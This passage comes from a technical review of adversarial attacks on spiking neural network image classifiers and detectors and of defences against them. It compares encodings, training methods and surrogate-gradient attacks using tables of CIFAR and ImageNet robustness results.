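| FEEL-SNN | 70.1% | 52.5% | 2.1% |
| Sparse gradients | 66.8% | 61.4% | 8.0% |
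| MPD-SGR | 70.4% | 64.2% | 9.0% |

The four methods rank in the same order under noise, which needs no gradient, as under PGD. The networks that scored higher under attack therefore seem to respond less to typical perturbations. How they respond to the worst perturbation is less certain, because none of these papers used an attack that adapts its surrogate to each input, such as Wang and colleagues' attack.

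The attacks in both tables also make a single change to a static image, using a gradient averaged over the time steps. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* that most robustness tests of SNNs rely on such averages. Averaging suits an image that the network sees at every step, but an attacker can change an event stream differently at each step.

Threshold guarding is the only method in this section with results on event-camera data. On CIFAR10-DVS with WRN-16, adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under fifty-step PGD from 44.2% to 46.2%. The success rate of an attack on the raw events fell from 44.3% to 31.0%. The paper doesn't define the denominator, so it is unclear whether these success rates include recordings that the network misclassified before the attack.

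## Training experiments that change spike rates and input encoding

In 2020, some SNNs seemed to resist attacks without any defence. Researchers attributed this to the random spikes that encoded the image and the low firing rates inside the network. Later methods deliberately change one or the other. Accuracies are again percentages of the whole test set, with an attack limit of 8/255.

### Fewer time steps and a stronger leak

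Sharmin and colleagues compared a conventional network, an SNN converted from it, and the same SNN after further training with surrogate gradients. Both SNNs used rate encoding. The black-box attacks used images altered to fool a separate conventional network.

| Data, network and attack | Conventional | Converted SNN | Further-trained SNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-5, no attack | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
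| White-box PGD | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Black-box PGD | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11, no attack | 67.1% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| White-box PGD | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Black-box PGD | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The further-trained SNN did best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the conventional network withstood white-box attacks better. The white-box rows are hard to compare because each network was tested on images made from its own gradient, and SNN gradients produced weaker attacks. For example, FGSM images made on a further-trained SNN reduced a separate conventional network's accuracy to 31.3%, while images made on a conventional network reduced it to 18.9%. In the black-box rows, all three networks were tested on the same images, but the further-trained SNN probably resembled the attacker's network least, which would also raise its score.

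Sharmin and colleagues then varied the number of time steps and the leak of the further-trained VGG-5. Cutting the time steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under black-box FGSM by about 5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 87.5%. They attribute the gain to the coarser representation of each pixel, but shorter runs also make the input noisier. The average of a mid-grey pixel's spikes has a standard deviation of 0.04 over 150 steps and 0.07 over 50, while the attack can change a pixel by at most 0.03.

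Lowering the leak factor to 0.95 raised accuracy under black-box attacks by 3 to 6 points. A lower leak factor makes neurons fire less often. With a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.1, a neuron needs 11 steps to fire if it keeps 99% of its potential at each step, and 14 if it keeps 95%. Sharmin and colleagues link the lower firing rate to robustness, but changing the leak also changes how long a disturbance lasts, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They limit their conclusion to gradient attacks on the networks they tested.

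### Changing the noise between time steps

These advantages mostly disappeared with direct encoding. *HIRE-SNN* (Kundu, Pedram and Beerel, 2021) found that a directly encoded VGG-11 had 6.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under black-box PGD, compared with 15.3% for its conventional counterpart. Running it for fewer steps didn't help, and a stronger leak reduced disturbances only within a certain range. The directly encoded networks fired fewer spikes in total than rate-encoded ones but more per time step, especially in the early layers. The paper suggests that spikes per step are therefore the better measure of sparsity.

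Their training method uses the time steps that direct encoding spends on repeating the image. It divides them into equal periods and shows a differently altered image in each one. With four time steps and two periods, training on a new image could go as follows:

1. The network sees the original image for two steps.
2. The trainer computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the pixels, then updates the weights.
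3. It moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the total change within a limit.
4. The network sees the altered image for the other two steps, and the trainer updates the weights again.

This is adversarial training with one attack step per period. It takes no longer than ordinary training because the total number of time steps stays the same, and it needs less memory because each backward pass covers only one period.

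HIRE-SNN's gains were modest against white-box PGD, the stronger attack. For VGG-5 on CIFAR-10, Kundu and colleagues' ordinary network had 5.3% accuracy under this attack, and Wu and colleagues list 9.1% for HIRE-SNN. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, the figures are 2.9% and 7.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about half a percentage point in both cases.

### Adversarial training with random spikes

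Training a rate-encoded network requires a gradient that passes through the random draw of input spikes. In their 2024 work on certificates for rate encoding, Mukhoty and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at each input spike back to the pixel and sums the copies over all time steps. If the four spikes of a pixel have gradients of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the pixel's gradient is 0.5, which is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel.

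The straight-through estimator is only approximate. With one time step, the exact slope of the average score is the score with the spike minus the score without it. The estimator instead uses the network's surrogate slope at whichever value the encoder drew. The two agree if the score is linear in the spike, which is not generally true of a spiking network.

Training used a single random draw for each gradient, so an epoch took as long as with direct encoding. On CIFAR-10, that was 106 seconds with FGSM examples and 150 with PGD examples, compared with 65 for ordinary training. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for four time steps. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any attack tried, and seven-step PGD produced it in every row.

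| Encoding | Training | Runs per prediction | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ordinary | 1 | 92.2% | 0.1% |
| Direct | FGSM examples, RAT penalty | 1 | 84.1% | 42.8% |
| Direct | PGD examples, RAT penalty | 1 | 83.3% | 44.4% |
| Rate | Ordinary | 1 | 79.6% | 37.4% |
| Rate | Ordinary | 10 | 83.2% | 37.7% |
| Rate | FGSM examples | 1 | 76.9% | 51.6% |
| Rate | FGSM examples | 10 | 80.2% | 52.3% |
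| Rate | PGD examples | 1 | 76.4% | 51.6% |
| Rate | PGD examples | 10 | 80.5% | 53.1% |

Mukhoty and colleagues write that rate encoding with ten runs beats direct encoding with RAT by 9 points after FGSM training and 18 after PGD training. Their table supports the FGSM figure, with a difference of 9.5 points, but the PGD difference should be 8.6, or 7.2 with a single run. The text also overstates the gain on CIFAR-100 after PGD training, which is 13 points in the text but 1.2 in the table. Rate encoding also lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images by 7.5 points.

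Even the corrected gain depends on how the attack handled the randomness. The gradient changes with every random draw, as it does with the noise in threshold guarding, and Mukhoty and colleagues (2024) don't describe averaging it over several draws.

In their 2025 work on signed rate encoding, Mukhoty and colleagues measured 48.8% accuracy under PGD for a rate-encoded network trained on PGD examples, using one draw per gradient and one run per prediction. Accuracy fell to 43.7% when both the attack and the prediction averaged over ten draws. With ordinary training, the same change lowered accuracy from 38.9% to 33.3%.

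The 43.7% is slightly below the 44.4% for direct encoding with RAT. The two papers used different training and attack settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it leaves little reason to rely on the 8.6-point advantage.

### Gaussian noise that lasts for the whole run

Wu and colleagues replaced the random spikes with Gaussian noise. Their method, RSC-SNN, adds noise to the image once, clips each pixel to the range from black to white, and gives the network the same noisy image at every time step. The next table gives their results for VGG-5 on CIFAR-10.

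| Encoding | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD averaged over draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Rate | 83.2% | 31.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Gaussian, variance 0.1 | 80.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 28.7% |
| Gaussian, variance 0.5 | 78.7% | 66.6% | 58.9% | 48.9% |

With the stronger noise, accuracy on unaltered images was 12 points lower than with direct encoding. Averaging the attack lowered robust accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but the networks still scored far higher than the directly encoded one. Wu and colleagues report no averaged attack on rate encoding, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage over rate encoding would remain under such an attack.

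Clipping may explain part of the drop. At a variance of 0.5, the noise turns nearly half of mid-grey pixels black or white. A small change to a clipped pixel has no effect, so if the attack differentiates through the clipping, it gets no gradient for that pixel from that noise draw. Averaging over several draws can recover a gradient, because some of them leave the pixel unclipped.

Wu and colleagues call Gaussian noise and rate encoding conceptually equivalent because both leave a pixel's average brightness unchanged. But clipping the Gaussian noise raises a black pixel's average brightness from 0 to about 0.13 when the variance is 0.1. Rate encoding also draws new spikes at every time step, so much of its noise averages out, whereas noise that stays fixed across steps does not.

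This difference probably accounts for much of the gap in the table. Rate encoding ran for 16 steps, so the average of a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.125. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32 before clipping, however long the network runs. Wu and colleagues also tried fresh Gaussian noise at every step and found a smaller gain in robustness and a smaller loss of accuracy, as expected under this explanation.

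The benefit shrank on ImageNet. With SEW-ResNet-18, Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 gave 53.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 7.4% under PGD. Rate encoding gave 52.3% and 4.7%, and direct encoding gave 64.4% and 0.0%. Training the SNN to imitate a conventional network's outputs and changing the loss raised the results for Gaussian noise to 54.8% and 8.8%.

### Signed spikes

Signed rate encoding is meant to recover some of the accuracy lost to random spikes. It subtracts the data set's average brightness from each pixel and uses the size of the difference as the spike probability. Pixels brighter than average send spikes of +1, and darker ones send spikes of −1.

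For CIFAR-10, the average is about 0.42. A pixel at 0.5 therefore fires with probability 0.08 instead of 0.5, and two independent draws differ 15% of the time instead of 50%. A dark pixel at 0.1 becomes noisier because its firing probability rises from 0.1 to 0.32. Over a whole image, the expected number of differing entries per step falls only from 994 to 942 out of 3,072.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for four time steps, with the prediction and the attack both averaged over ten draws. The last row uses training examples in which an attack changed up to five input spikes per time step after encoding.

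| Training | Rate, no attack | Rate, PGD | Signed, no attack | Signed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 33.3% | 85.5% | 33.0% |
| PGD examples | 81.6% | 43.7% | 83.4% | 43.3% |
| Changed spikes | 79.0% | 34.0% | 82.7% | 45.2% |

In the first two rows, signed spikes raised accuracy by one to two points on unaltered images and lowered it by less than half a point under PGD. Less randomness can't fully explain the gain, because on CIFAR-100 the accuracy of a single run after ordinary training rose from 50.6% to 54.7% even though the expected number of differing entries also rose slightly, from 953 to 964. Centring the data around zero may make the network easier to train.

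The paper's most impressive scores come from the network in the last row when it is tested on the same kind of spike changes. It classified 82.7% of unaltered images correctly and 85.7% of images with up to ten changed spikes per step. On SVHN, the corresponding network's accuracy rose from 90.9% to 96.2%. The attack failed in both cases, since the networks were less accurate on unaltered images. It chooses its changes using a single gradient computed from the correct label, so the network may have learned to recognise the label from the changes. The scores under PGD are therefore better evidence of robustness.

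### Adjustable randomness

In stochastic quantisation encoding, the random rounding method of Liu and colleagues, the number of brightness intervals, $N$, controls the amount of noise. With $N = 2$, a pixel at 0.6 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Its average is still 0.6, but its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.24 under rate encoding. For any $N$, the variance is at most $1/(4N^2)$.

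The next table gives results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with eight time steps and ordinary training. For the white-box column, Liu and colleagues tried several surrogate gradients and a gradient based on firing rates, and reported the result of the strongest attack. The black-box attack images were generated on a directly encoded network.

| Encoding | No attack | White-box PGD, 50 steps | Black-box PGD, 50 steps |
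|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.9% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Quantised, $N = 2$ | 87.4% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Rate | 81.7% | 14.7% | 62.9% |

Using two intervals reduced accuracy much less than rate encoding did, but also gave less than half the white-box robustness. By $N = 8$, accuracy under the white-box attacks was close to zero. The method was more useful when combined with RAT, raising accuracy under fifty-step PGD from 13.2% to 24.1% and lowering accuracy on unaltered images from 90.4% to 87.4%.

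These white-box scores are probably too high. Liu and colleagues don't describe averaging the attack over random draws, and their results suggest that the noise disrupted it. On the directly encoded network with RAT, ten-step Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than ten-step PGD, leaving 17.3% accuracy instead of 19.1%. With two-interval encoding, Auto-PGD was much weaker than PGD, leaving 43.4% instead of 30.2%. Random inputs can cause Auto-PGD to adjust its step size in response to a lucky draw rather than real progress.

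### Firing rates inside the network

Lowering the input's spike rate doesn't necessarily lower the rate in the rest of the network. On CIFAR-10, signed encoding cut the input rate from 0.48 to 0.22 spikes per pixel per step, but the average rate across the network rose from 0.053 to 0.061. To control how often hidden neurons fire, training has to penalise their firing directly.

*Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks* (2022) uses the penalty

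$$\frac{k}{2}\sum_l\left(\bar n_l-\nu\right)^2,$$

where $\bar n_l$ is the average number of spikes that hidden neuron $l$ fires per example in a batch, $\nu$ is the target and $k$ sets the strength. For the spoken digits of Spiking Heidelberg Digits, the target is 14 spikes per recording. The penalty discourages both silence and excessive firing because either makes the network perform worse. *Forward Direct Feedback Alignment for Online Gradient Estimates of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) also steers firing rates towards a target, mainly to save energy, and suggests that this can improve generalisation and stability.

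Neither mentions resistance to attacks as a motive, and the formula gives little reason to expect it. A neuron that fires 28 times for half the recordings and never for the rest averages exactly the target of 14, so the penalty doesn't limit how strongly the neuron responds to a change of input. It also doesn't keep silent neurons' potentials away from the threshold.

The evidence that sparse firing works as a defence is indirect, because it comes from comparisons that also changed the encoding, the leak or the number of time steps. No published experiment seems to have trained the same network with and without a penalty on hidden-layer firing rates and then attacked both versions.

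### What randomness buys and costs

Random encoding does make networks more stable under disturbances that don't rely on a gradient. In the 2024 tests by Mukhoty and colleagues, an ordinarily trained rate-encoded network had 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, when its predictions were decided by a vote over ten runs. A directly encoded network trained with the RAT penalty but no adversarial examples had 60.3%. However, training on random spikes prepares a network for this kind of test, and random noise is much milder than an attack.

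The vote takes ten runs of four time steps, or 40 steps in total, which is ten times the work of a single run. If a chip makes the runs one after another, the answer also takes ten times as long. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs ten copies of the network and doesn't reduce the extra energy use. For the network trained on PGD examples in 2024, voting raised accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points and accuracy under attack by 1.5 points.

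A single longer run can improve accuracy with less computation than a vote over several short runs. With signed encoding and ordinary training, one run of eight steps reached 85.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, nearly matching the 85.5% from a vote over ten runs of four steps. Accuracy under PGD was also similar, at 32.4% for the single run and 33.0% for the vote, but the attack on the single run didn't average over draws, so its score is probably more inflated. The Bernoulli certificate also weakens as the number of steps grows.

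Rate encoding can be slow and use a lot of energy even without a vote, because it often needs long runs. Kundu and colleagues estimate that rate-encoded networks had up to 25 times the delay of their directly encoded ones and used up to about 4.6 times the computation energy. The energy gap is smaller, probably because rate-encoded networks fire fewer spikes per step.

### Inputs that are already events

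An event camera or a cochlea model delivers spikes directly, so there is no brightness value for an encoder to turn into random spikes, centre around zero or round to a nearby level. A defender can still add noise by deleting, inserting or moving events, but this alters the recorded data, and timing noise may remove information the network needs.

Changing the number of time steps also affects still images and recordings differently. A shorter run repeats a still image fewer times, but dividing a fixed-length recording into fewer steps widens the time bins and discards more of the timing. HIRE-SNN's training scheme has a similar problem with recordings, because each period contains only part of the gesture or word, whereas each period of a still image contains the whole picture. Its noise steps are sized for pixel values, so they don't suit binary events either.

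The leak and the hidden firing rates can still be adjusted because neither depends on an encoder. The penalty with a target of 14 spikes already helps training on speech events, but it has not been tested as a defence there.

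## What stronger attacks show about reported robustness

Most of the robustness scores in the last three sections come from attacks that followed a surrogate gradient. When such an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the limit or the surrogate gradient pointed in a useless direction. *Attacking the Spike* calls the second case gradient masking, where a model appears robust only because the attacker computed its gradient badly. Conventional networks can have this problem too, but a careful attacker can usually compute their gradients. In a spiking network the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so every gradient attack depends on a surrogate.

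### How sharp and flat surrogates fail

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of a wrong class. One hidden neuron is 0.05 below its threshold, and its spike would add 1 to that score. Five others are 0.6 below theirs, and each of their spikes would subtract 1. Brightening a certain pixel raises all six potentials by up to 0.1. The attacker should brighten it, because only the first neuron will then fire.

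With the arctangent surrogate and a sharpness of $k = 2$, the first neuron contributes 0.98 to the gradient and each of the other five contributes −0.22. The total is −0.12, so the attack darkens the pixel and fails. At this sharpness, the surrogate is flat enough to give weight to five spikes that no allowed change can produce. With $k = 20$, the total is +2.74 and the attack succeeds.

Sharp surrogates do worse when a change has to pass through many layers. With $k = 20$, a neuron 0.3 from its threshold has a derivative of 0.11, so the product along a path through five such neurons is about 0.00002, compared with about 200 if each neuron is 0.05 from its threshold. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient that was small everywhere would do no harm, but here the sign depends almost entirely on the few paths whose neurons are all close to the threshold. Triangular and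 rectangular surrogates drop to exactly zero beyond some distance, so PGD never changes a pixel if every path from it includes a neuron beyond that distance.

The choice of surrogate gradient can greatly change how robust a network appears. *Attacking the Spike* used Auto-PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) on 1,000 images that each network classified correctly before the attack. Against a HIRE-SNN network on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 31.3% of the images with the least effective surrogate and 98.5% with the most effective. Since the network was 89.0% accurate on unaltered images, its robust accuracy would be about 61% with the least effective surrogate and 1% with the most effective.

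The best surrogate in that test came from HIRE-SNN's training algorithm. On CIFAR-100, attacks using the same surrogate succeeded on 68.0% of images, while attacks using a piecewise linear one succeeded on 95.9%. So attackers can't rely on the training surrogate, even if they know it.

One remedy is Özdenizci and Legenstein's ensemble attack, which tries many surrogate gradients on each image. They used it on the RAT networks that Ding and colleagues had trained. The table shows accuracy over the whole test set at a perturbation size of 8/255. The targeted attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.

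| Attack | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | CIFAR-100, WRN-16 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, training surrogate | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, ensemble | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, ensemble | 7.7% | 4.7% |

The first row reproduces the published scores. Changing only the surrogates removed about a third of the reported robustness, and the stronger optimiser removed almost half of what was left on CIFAR-10.

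### Estimates from firing rates and membrane potentials

An ensemble still consists of fixed surrogates, and it may be that none of them suits the network. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Bu, Ding and colleagues replaced the derivative of each spike with the derivative of a neuron's average firing rate. They first checked whether spike timing mattered in image classifiers by shuffling the order of every neuron's output spikes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, falling from 93.1% to 92.2% for one VGG-11 network, so an attacker loses little by ignoring the timing.

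The method needs the slope of the firing rate with respect to the input current. For the example neuron, with a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.5, a constant input below 0.5 never produces a spike, and above that the firing rate rises in steps. Bu and colleagues replace this curve with two straight lines, with a slope of 0.2 for inputs up to 0.5 and 0.6 for inputs from 0.5 to 2, so the gradient is zero only outside the range the lines cover.

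On an undefended VGG-11 network with no leak, the rate-based gradient raised FGSM's success rate on correctly classified images from 86.3% to 93.7%. Five-step PGD already succeeded on 99.5% of them, which left almost no room for improvement.

Bu and colleagues also tested whether a stronger leak protects a network, as Sharmin and colleagues had suggested from results on a smaller, rate-encoded network. On VGG-11 with direct encoding, FGSM with the rate-based gradient succeeded on 93.7% of images with no leak and 93.6% with a leak factor of 0.5. With the ordinary surrogate gradient, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. The spiking networks were no more robust than a comparable conventional network at any leak factor tested.

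*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a trained network doesn't store the surrogate used to train it, so an attacker who copies a network from a device has to choose one. The paper's potential-dependent surrogate is a bell curve whose width equals the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the membrane potentials in each channel, so the curve is flatter when the potentials are more scattered. Its centre is $0.5\sigma$ above the threshold, because most potentials lie below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

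On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD perturbations of up to 2/255, PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 28.2% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with the training surrogate and on 62.2% with the potential-dependent surrogate. The corresponding robust accuracies are about 65% and 34%.

### A surrogate that adapts to each neuron and input

A single width for a whole channel is still a compromise, because some neurons in the channel may be close to the threshold and others far away. Wang and colleagues set the sharpness separately for every neuron, time step and input, and keep adjusting it during the attack. They begin with a measure of how much a surrogate $g$ has vanished at distance $x$ from the threshold:

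$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt .$$

The area under every surrogate is 1, so $G(x)$ is the share of that area closer to the threshold than the neuron is. For the arctangent surrogate at a distance of 0.4, $G(x)$ is 0.57 with $k = 2$ and 0.95 with $k = 20$. For the true step, it is 1 at every distance except zero, because the gradient has vanished there.

A surrogate never rises as the distance grows, so $G$ climbs more and more slowly, and its average over several distances can't exceed its value at the average distance. This gives the bound. If a neuron's average distance from the threshold during the attack is $d$, the average of $G$ is at most a chosen level $A$ whenever

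$$k \le \frac{\omega}{d}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$$

for the arctangent surrogate. Wang and colleagues use the largest $k$ that this allows, since a sharper surrogate is closer to the true step.

With $A = 0.87$, $\omega$ is about 3.07. In the earlier example, the neuron at a distance of 0.05 has a sharpness of 61 and a derivative of 1.26, while those at 0.6 have a sharpness of 5.1 and a derivative of 0.105. The total is +0.74, so the attack correctly brightens the pixel, but distant neurons have much more influence than with $k = 20$.

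The average distance isn't known in advance, so the attack estimates it with a running average for each neuron, giving the old value 90% of the weight at each iteration. It also adds 1.5 times the average deviation, which makes the surrogate slightly flatter than the basic formula would.

The bound limits how much of the gradient vanishes, but it doesn't guarantee that what remains points in a harmful direction. Wang and colleagues choose $A$ by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. This is legitimate because an altered image that changes the prediction is a valid counterexample however the attacker found it.

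The second part of the method is a new step rule. PGD moves every pixel by the full step $\eta$, even if its gradient changes sign each time. Wang and colleagues instead use

$$\text{step} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},\, -\eta,\, \eta\right),$$

where $m$ is a decaying sum of past gradients and $v$ a decaying sum of their squares, both after normalisation. If we ignore the normalisation and use their decay settings, a pixel with a steady gradient settles at a step of about $0.89\eta$. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same size but reverses every time moves by only $0.30\eta$. The clipping stops any pixel from moving further than $\eta$ in one iteration.

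### Re-testing four training methods

Wang and colleagues trained their own SEW-ResNet19 networks with direct encoding and four time steps. All the training methods used five-step PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attacks had the same limit but ran for 100 iterations.

The methods were plain adversarial training, RAT, adversarial training with the gradient penalty of Liu and colleagues, and TRADES. TRADES comes from work on conventional networks and penalises differences between the outputs for the original and altered images. Arrows in the table lead from results with the surrogate used in training to results with the adaptive surrogate, both using the new step rule.

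| Data and training | No attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial | 78.7% | 75.11% → 88.44% | 24.9% → 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.0% | 70.99% → 86.44% | 29.0% → 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 77.9% | 60.37% → 77.00% | 39.6% → 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.1% | 66.24% → 79.56% | 33.8% → 20.4% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial | 51.9% | 88.26% → 93.19% | 11.7% → 6.8% |
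| CIFAR-100, RAT | 55.4% | 83.26% → 89.64% | 16.7% → 10.4% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient penalty | 52.1% | 82.73% → 87.68% | 17.3% → 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% | 84.15% → 89.22% | 15.9% → 10.8% |

The last column is calculated, and its values depend on the denominator of the rates, which the paper doesn't define. The rates appear to count every wrong answer in the whole test set, including images that the network misclassified before the attack. They can't count only the errors caused by the attack as a share of the whole set, because 88.44% is more than the 78.7% of images that were classified correctly before it. They are also unlikely to be shares of the correctly classified inputs, since every rate on the event-camera set CIFAR10-DVS is a multiple of 0.1%, which fits a test set of 1,000 recordings. If they were such shares, the four robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 would be 9.1%, 10.9%,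 17.9% and 16.6%, in the same order.

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive surrogate cut the apparent robustness of plain adversarial training and RAT by more than half, and that of the other two methods by about 40%, but the ranking of the four methods didn't change.

RAT's lead over plain adversarial training shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 2.0. The remaining lead is larger than one would expect from the choice of test images, but the paper gives one result per method, and two training runs of the same method might differ by as much. RAT was also 1.3 points more accurate on unaltered images. Its lead on CIFAR-100 was larger, at 3.6 points.

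The evidence for the gradient penalty is stronger. Under the adaptive attack, it still doubled robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its lead over plain adversarial training fell only from 14.7 points to 11.4. If the penalty had worked mainly by hiding the gradient from the training surrogate, the attack should have removed most of that lead. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point in this experiment. TRADES kept a lead of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and had the highest accuracy on unaltered images in both data sets.

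Much of the increase in attack success came from choosing a better fixed surrogate. Against the plain adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks using the triangular surrogate from training succeeded 75.1% of the time. An arctangent surrogate with one well-chosen sharpness for all neurons raised this to 84.0%, and the adaptive version raised it to 88.4%. The step rule also helped, but only with a good gradient. Compared with Auto-PGD, it raised the success rate by 4.4 points with the adaptive surrogate and lowered it by 0.3 points with the training surrogate.

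The same experiments cast doubt on some earlier comparisons between attacks. With 100 iterations and the new step rule, attacks using the rate-based gradient succeeded on 65.1% of images and those using the potential-dependent one on 68.8%, both lower than with the ordinary training surrogate. Wang and colleagues suggest that these methods looked stronger in their original papers because the attacks there ran for ten iterations or fewer, which favours methods that progress quickly at first. The networks also differed, so a fair test of a new defence should probably include all of these gradients.

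Even the adaptive results are upper limits on robustness. Wang and colleagues found that the loss was still rising after 400 iterations and began to level off only near 1,000. Increasing the extra term that flattens the surrogate raised the attack's success rate from 88.4% to 89.3% against plain adversarial training, and from 77.0% to 77.9% against the gradient penalty.

### Parallel neurons and rate encoding

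The gap between attacks was largest for the parallel spiking neuron (PSN). This neuron never resets, and its potential at each step is a learned weighted sum of its inputs at all steps. A PSN network that Wang and colleagues trained on PGD examples classified 77.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

HART, an attack that combines firing rates with timing information, had a success rate of only 43.4% against this network. That result alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 57%, far above any other CIFAR-10 network in the study. The training surrogate raised the success rate to 78.6%, and the adaptive surrogate to 98.56%, leaving a robust accuracy of 1.4%. HART was derived for a particular kind of leaky neuron, which may be why it did poorly here. It was the second strongest attack on the standard leaky network.

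The rate-encoded network was much more robust. HART was the strongest attack, with a success rate of 63.6%, compared with 62.8% for the adaptive surrogate and 60.6% for the training surrogate. Robust accuracy was therefore about 36%, three times that of the directly encoded network with the same training. However, rate encoding lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.7% to 71.8%.

These attacks averaged the gradient over ten random draws per iteration, which addresses one of the main objections to earlier tests of rate encoding. But they ran for only 50 iterations instead of 100. They also kept the sharpness fixed while averaging over the draws, to avoid biasing the estimates. More iterations or draws might lower the score, though the small differences between the three gradients suggest that the choice of surrogate was not what mainly limited the attacks.

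### Weak attacks inside the training loop

Adversarial training depends on the same gradients, and its inner attack is usually only five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues conclude that this attack falls far short of the worst case and severely weakens the training.

A network can reduce its loss on such examples by becoming more stable or by making its surrogate gradient less useful to the attack. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. The PSN network may be an extreme case of the second, since it learned to correctly classify many of the images made with its own surrogate gradient but almost none of those made with the adaptive one.

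Using the adaptive attack during training would be slow. One hundred iterations on a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images took 15.4 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 11.3 seconds for the standard surrogate. An epoch has about 195 batches, so the attack alone would take about 50 minutes per epoch, or three and a half days for the 100 epochs that Wang and colleagues used.

Shortening the attack to five iterations would save time but lose most of the adaptation. The running average of each neuron's distance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each iteration, so after five iterations the starting value still has a weight of 59%. A trainer could perhaps carry the averages over from one epoch to the next, or start each neuron's average at a typical value for that neuron. No one seems to have tested either idea.

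Adversarial training can also begin before the network has spikes. Özdenizci and Legenstein trained a conventional network with TRADES, where the attack can use ordinary gradients, then converted it to a spiking network and fine-tuned it. Under their strongest ensemble attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 16.1%, compared with 7.7% for RAT, and the two were about equally accurate on unaltered images. This fits the view that training spiking networks directly is less effective because the attacks used during training are weak. However, the methods also differ in other ways, and the converted networks have not been tested against the adaptive attack.

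### Membrane methods without a re-test

Wang and colleagues did not re-test any of the methods that regulate membrane potentials. There also seems to be no independent re-test of MPD-SGR or threshold guarding, although an adaptive surrogate matters most for these methods.

Both methods shrink the surrogate gradient by changing where the potentials lie, and *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* names this as one of its aims. A triangular surrogate of width 1 gives no gradient to a neuron at a distance of 1 from the threshold. The adaptive surrogate becomes flatter as this distance grows, and with $A = 0.87$ it gives the same neuron a derivative of 0.063.

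The adaptive attack would therefore undo much of whatever protection comes from small surrogate gradients, but protection from fewer flipped spikes should remain. For MPD-SGR, the tests by Jiang and colleagues with random noise and a rate-based gradient suggest that some protection would remain. There is less reason to expect this for threshold guarding, because the margin penalty did little against many-step PGD even with an ordinary surrogate.

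### An object detector that kept its detections

The choice of score can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the objects in a photograph. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, and also counted the boxes that remained after the attack. Three detectors lost most of their boxes. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes under ten-step PGD at 8/255 and would have looked fairly robust by that count alone, but its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

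Kang and Baek attribute this to the detector's design rather than gradient masking. However, their attack, which tried to lower the total confidence of all boxes, removed 75% of them at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and only 29% at 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a good attack should remove at least about as many boxes at the larger limit.

Increasing the attack from ten steps to a hundred shrank the gap between the percentage of accuracy lost and the percentage of boxes lost from 63 points to 5.6, and Auto-PGD removed 89% of the boxes. Kang and Baek take the growing number of removed boxes as evidence that the gradients were informative. This increase also suggests that ten steps were too few, and that stopping the attack early caused much of the unusual behaviour.

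## Attacks and defences on event streams

Most attacks in the previous sections change every input value by up to 8/255. An event camera cannot send such a change because it either reports an event or reports nothing. An attacker who controls an event stream can instead add, delete or retime events. Many tests of defences on event data still use the pixel-wise limit, probably because the software for images already supports it.

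### One spike train under each kind of change

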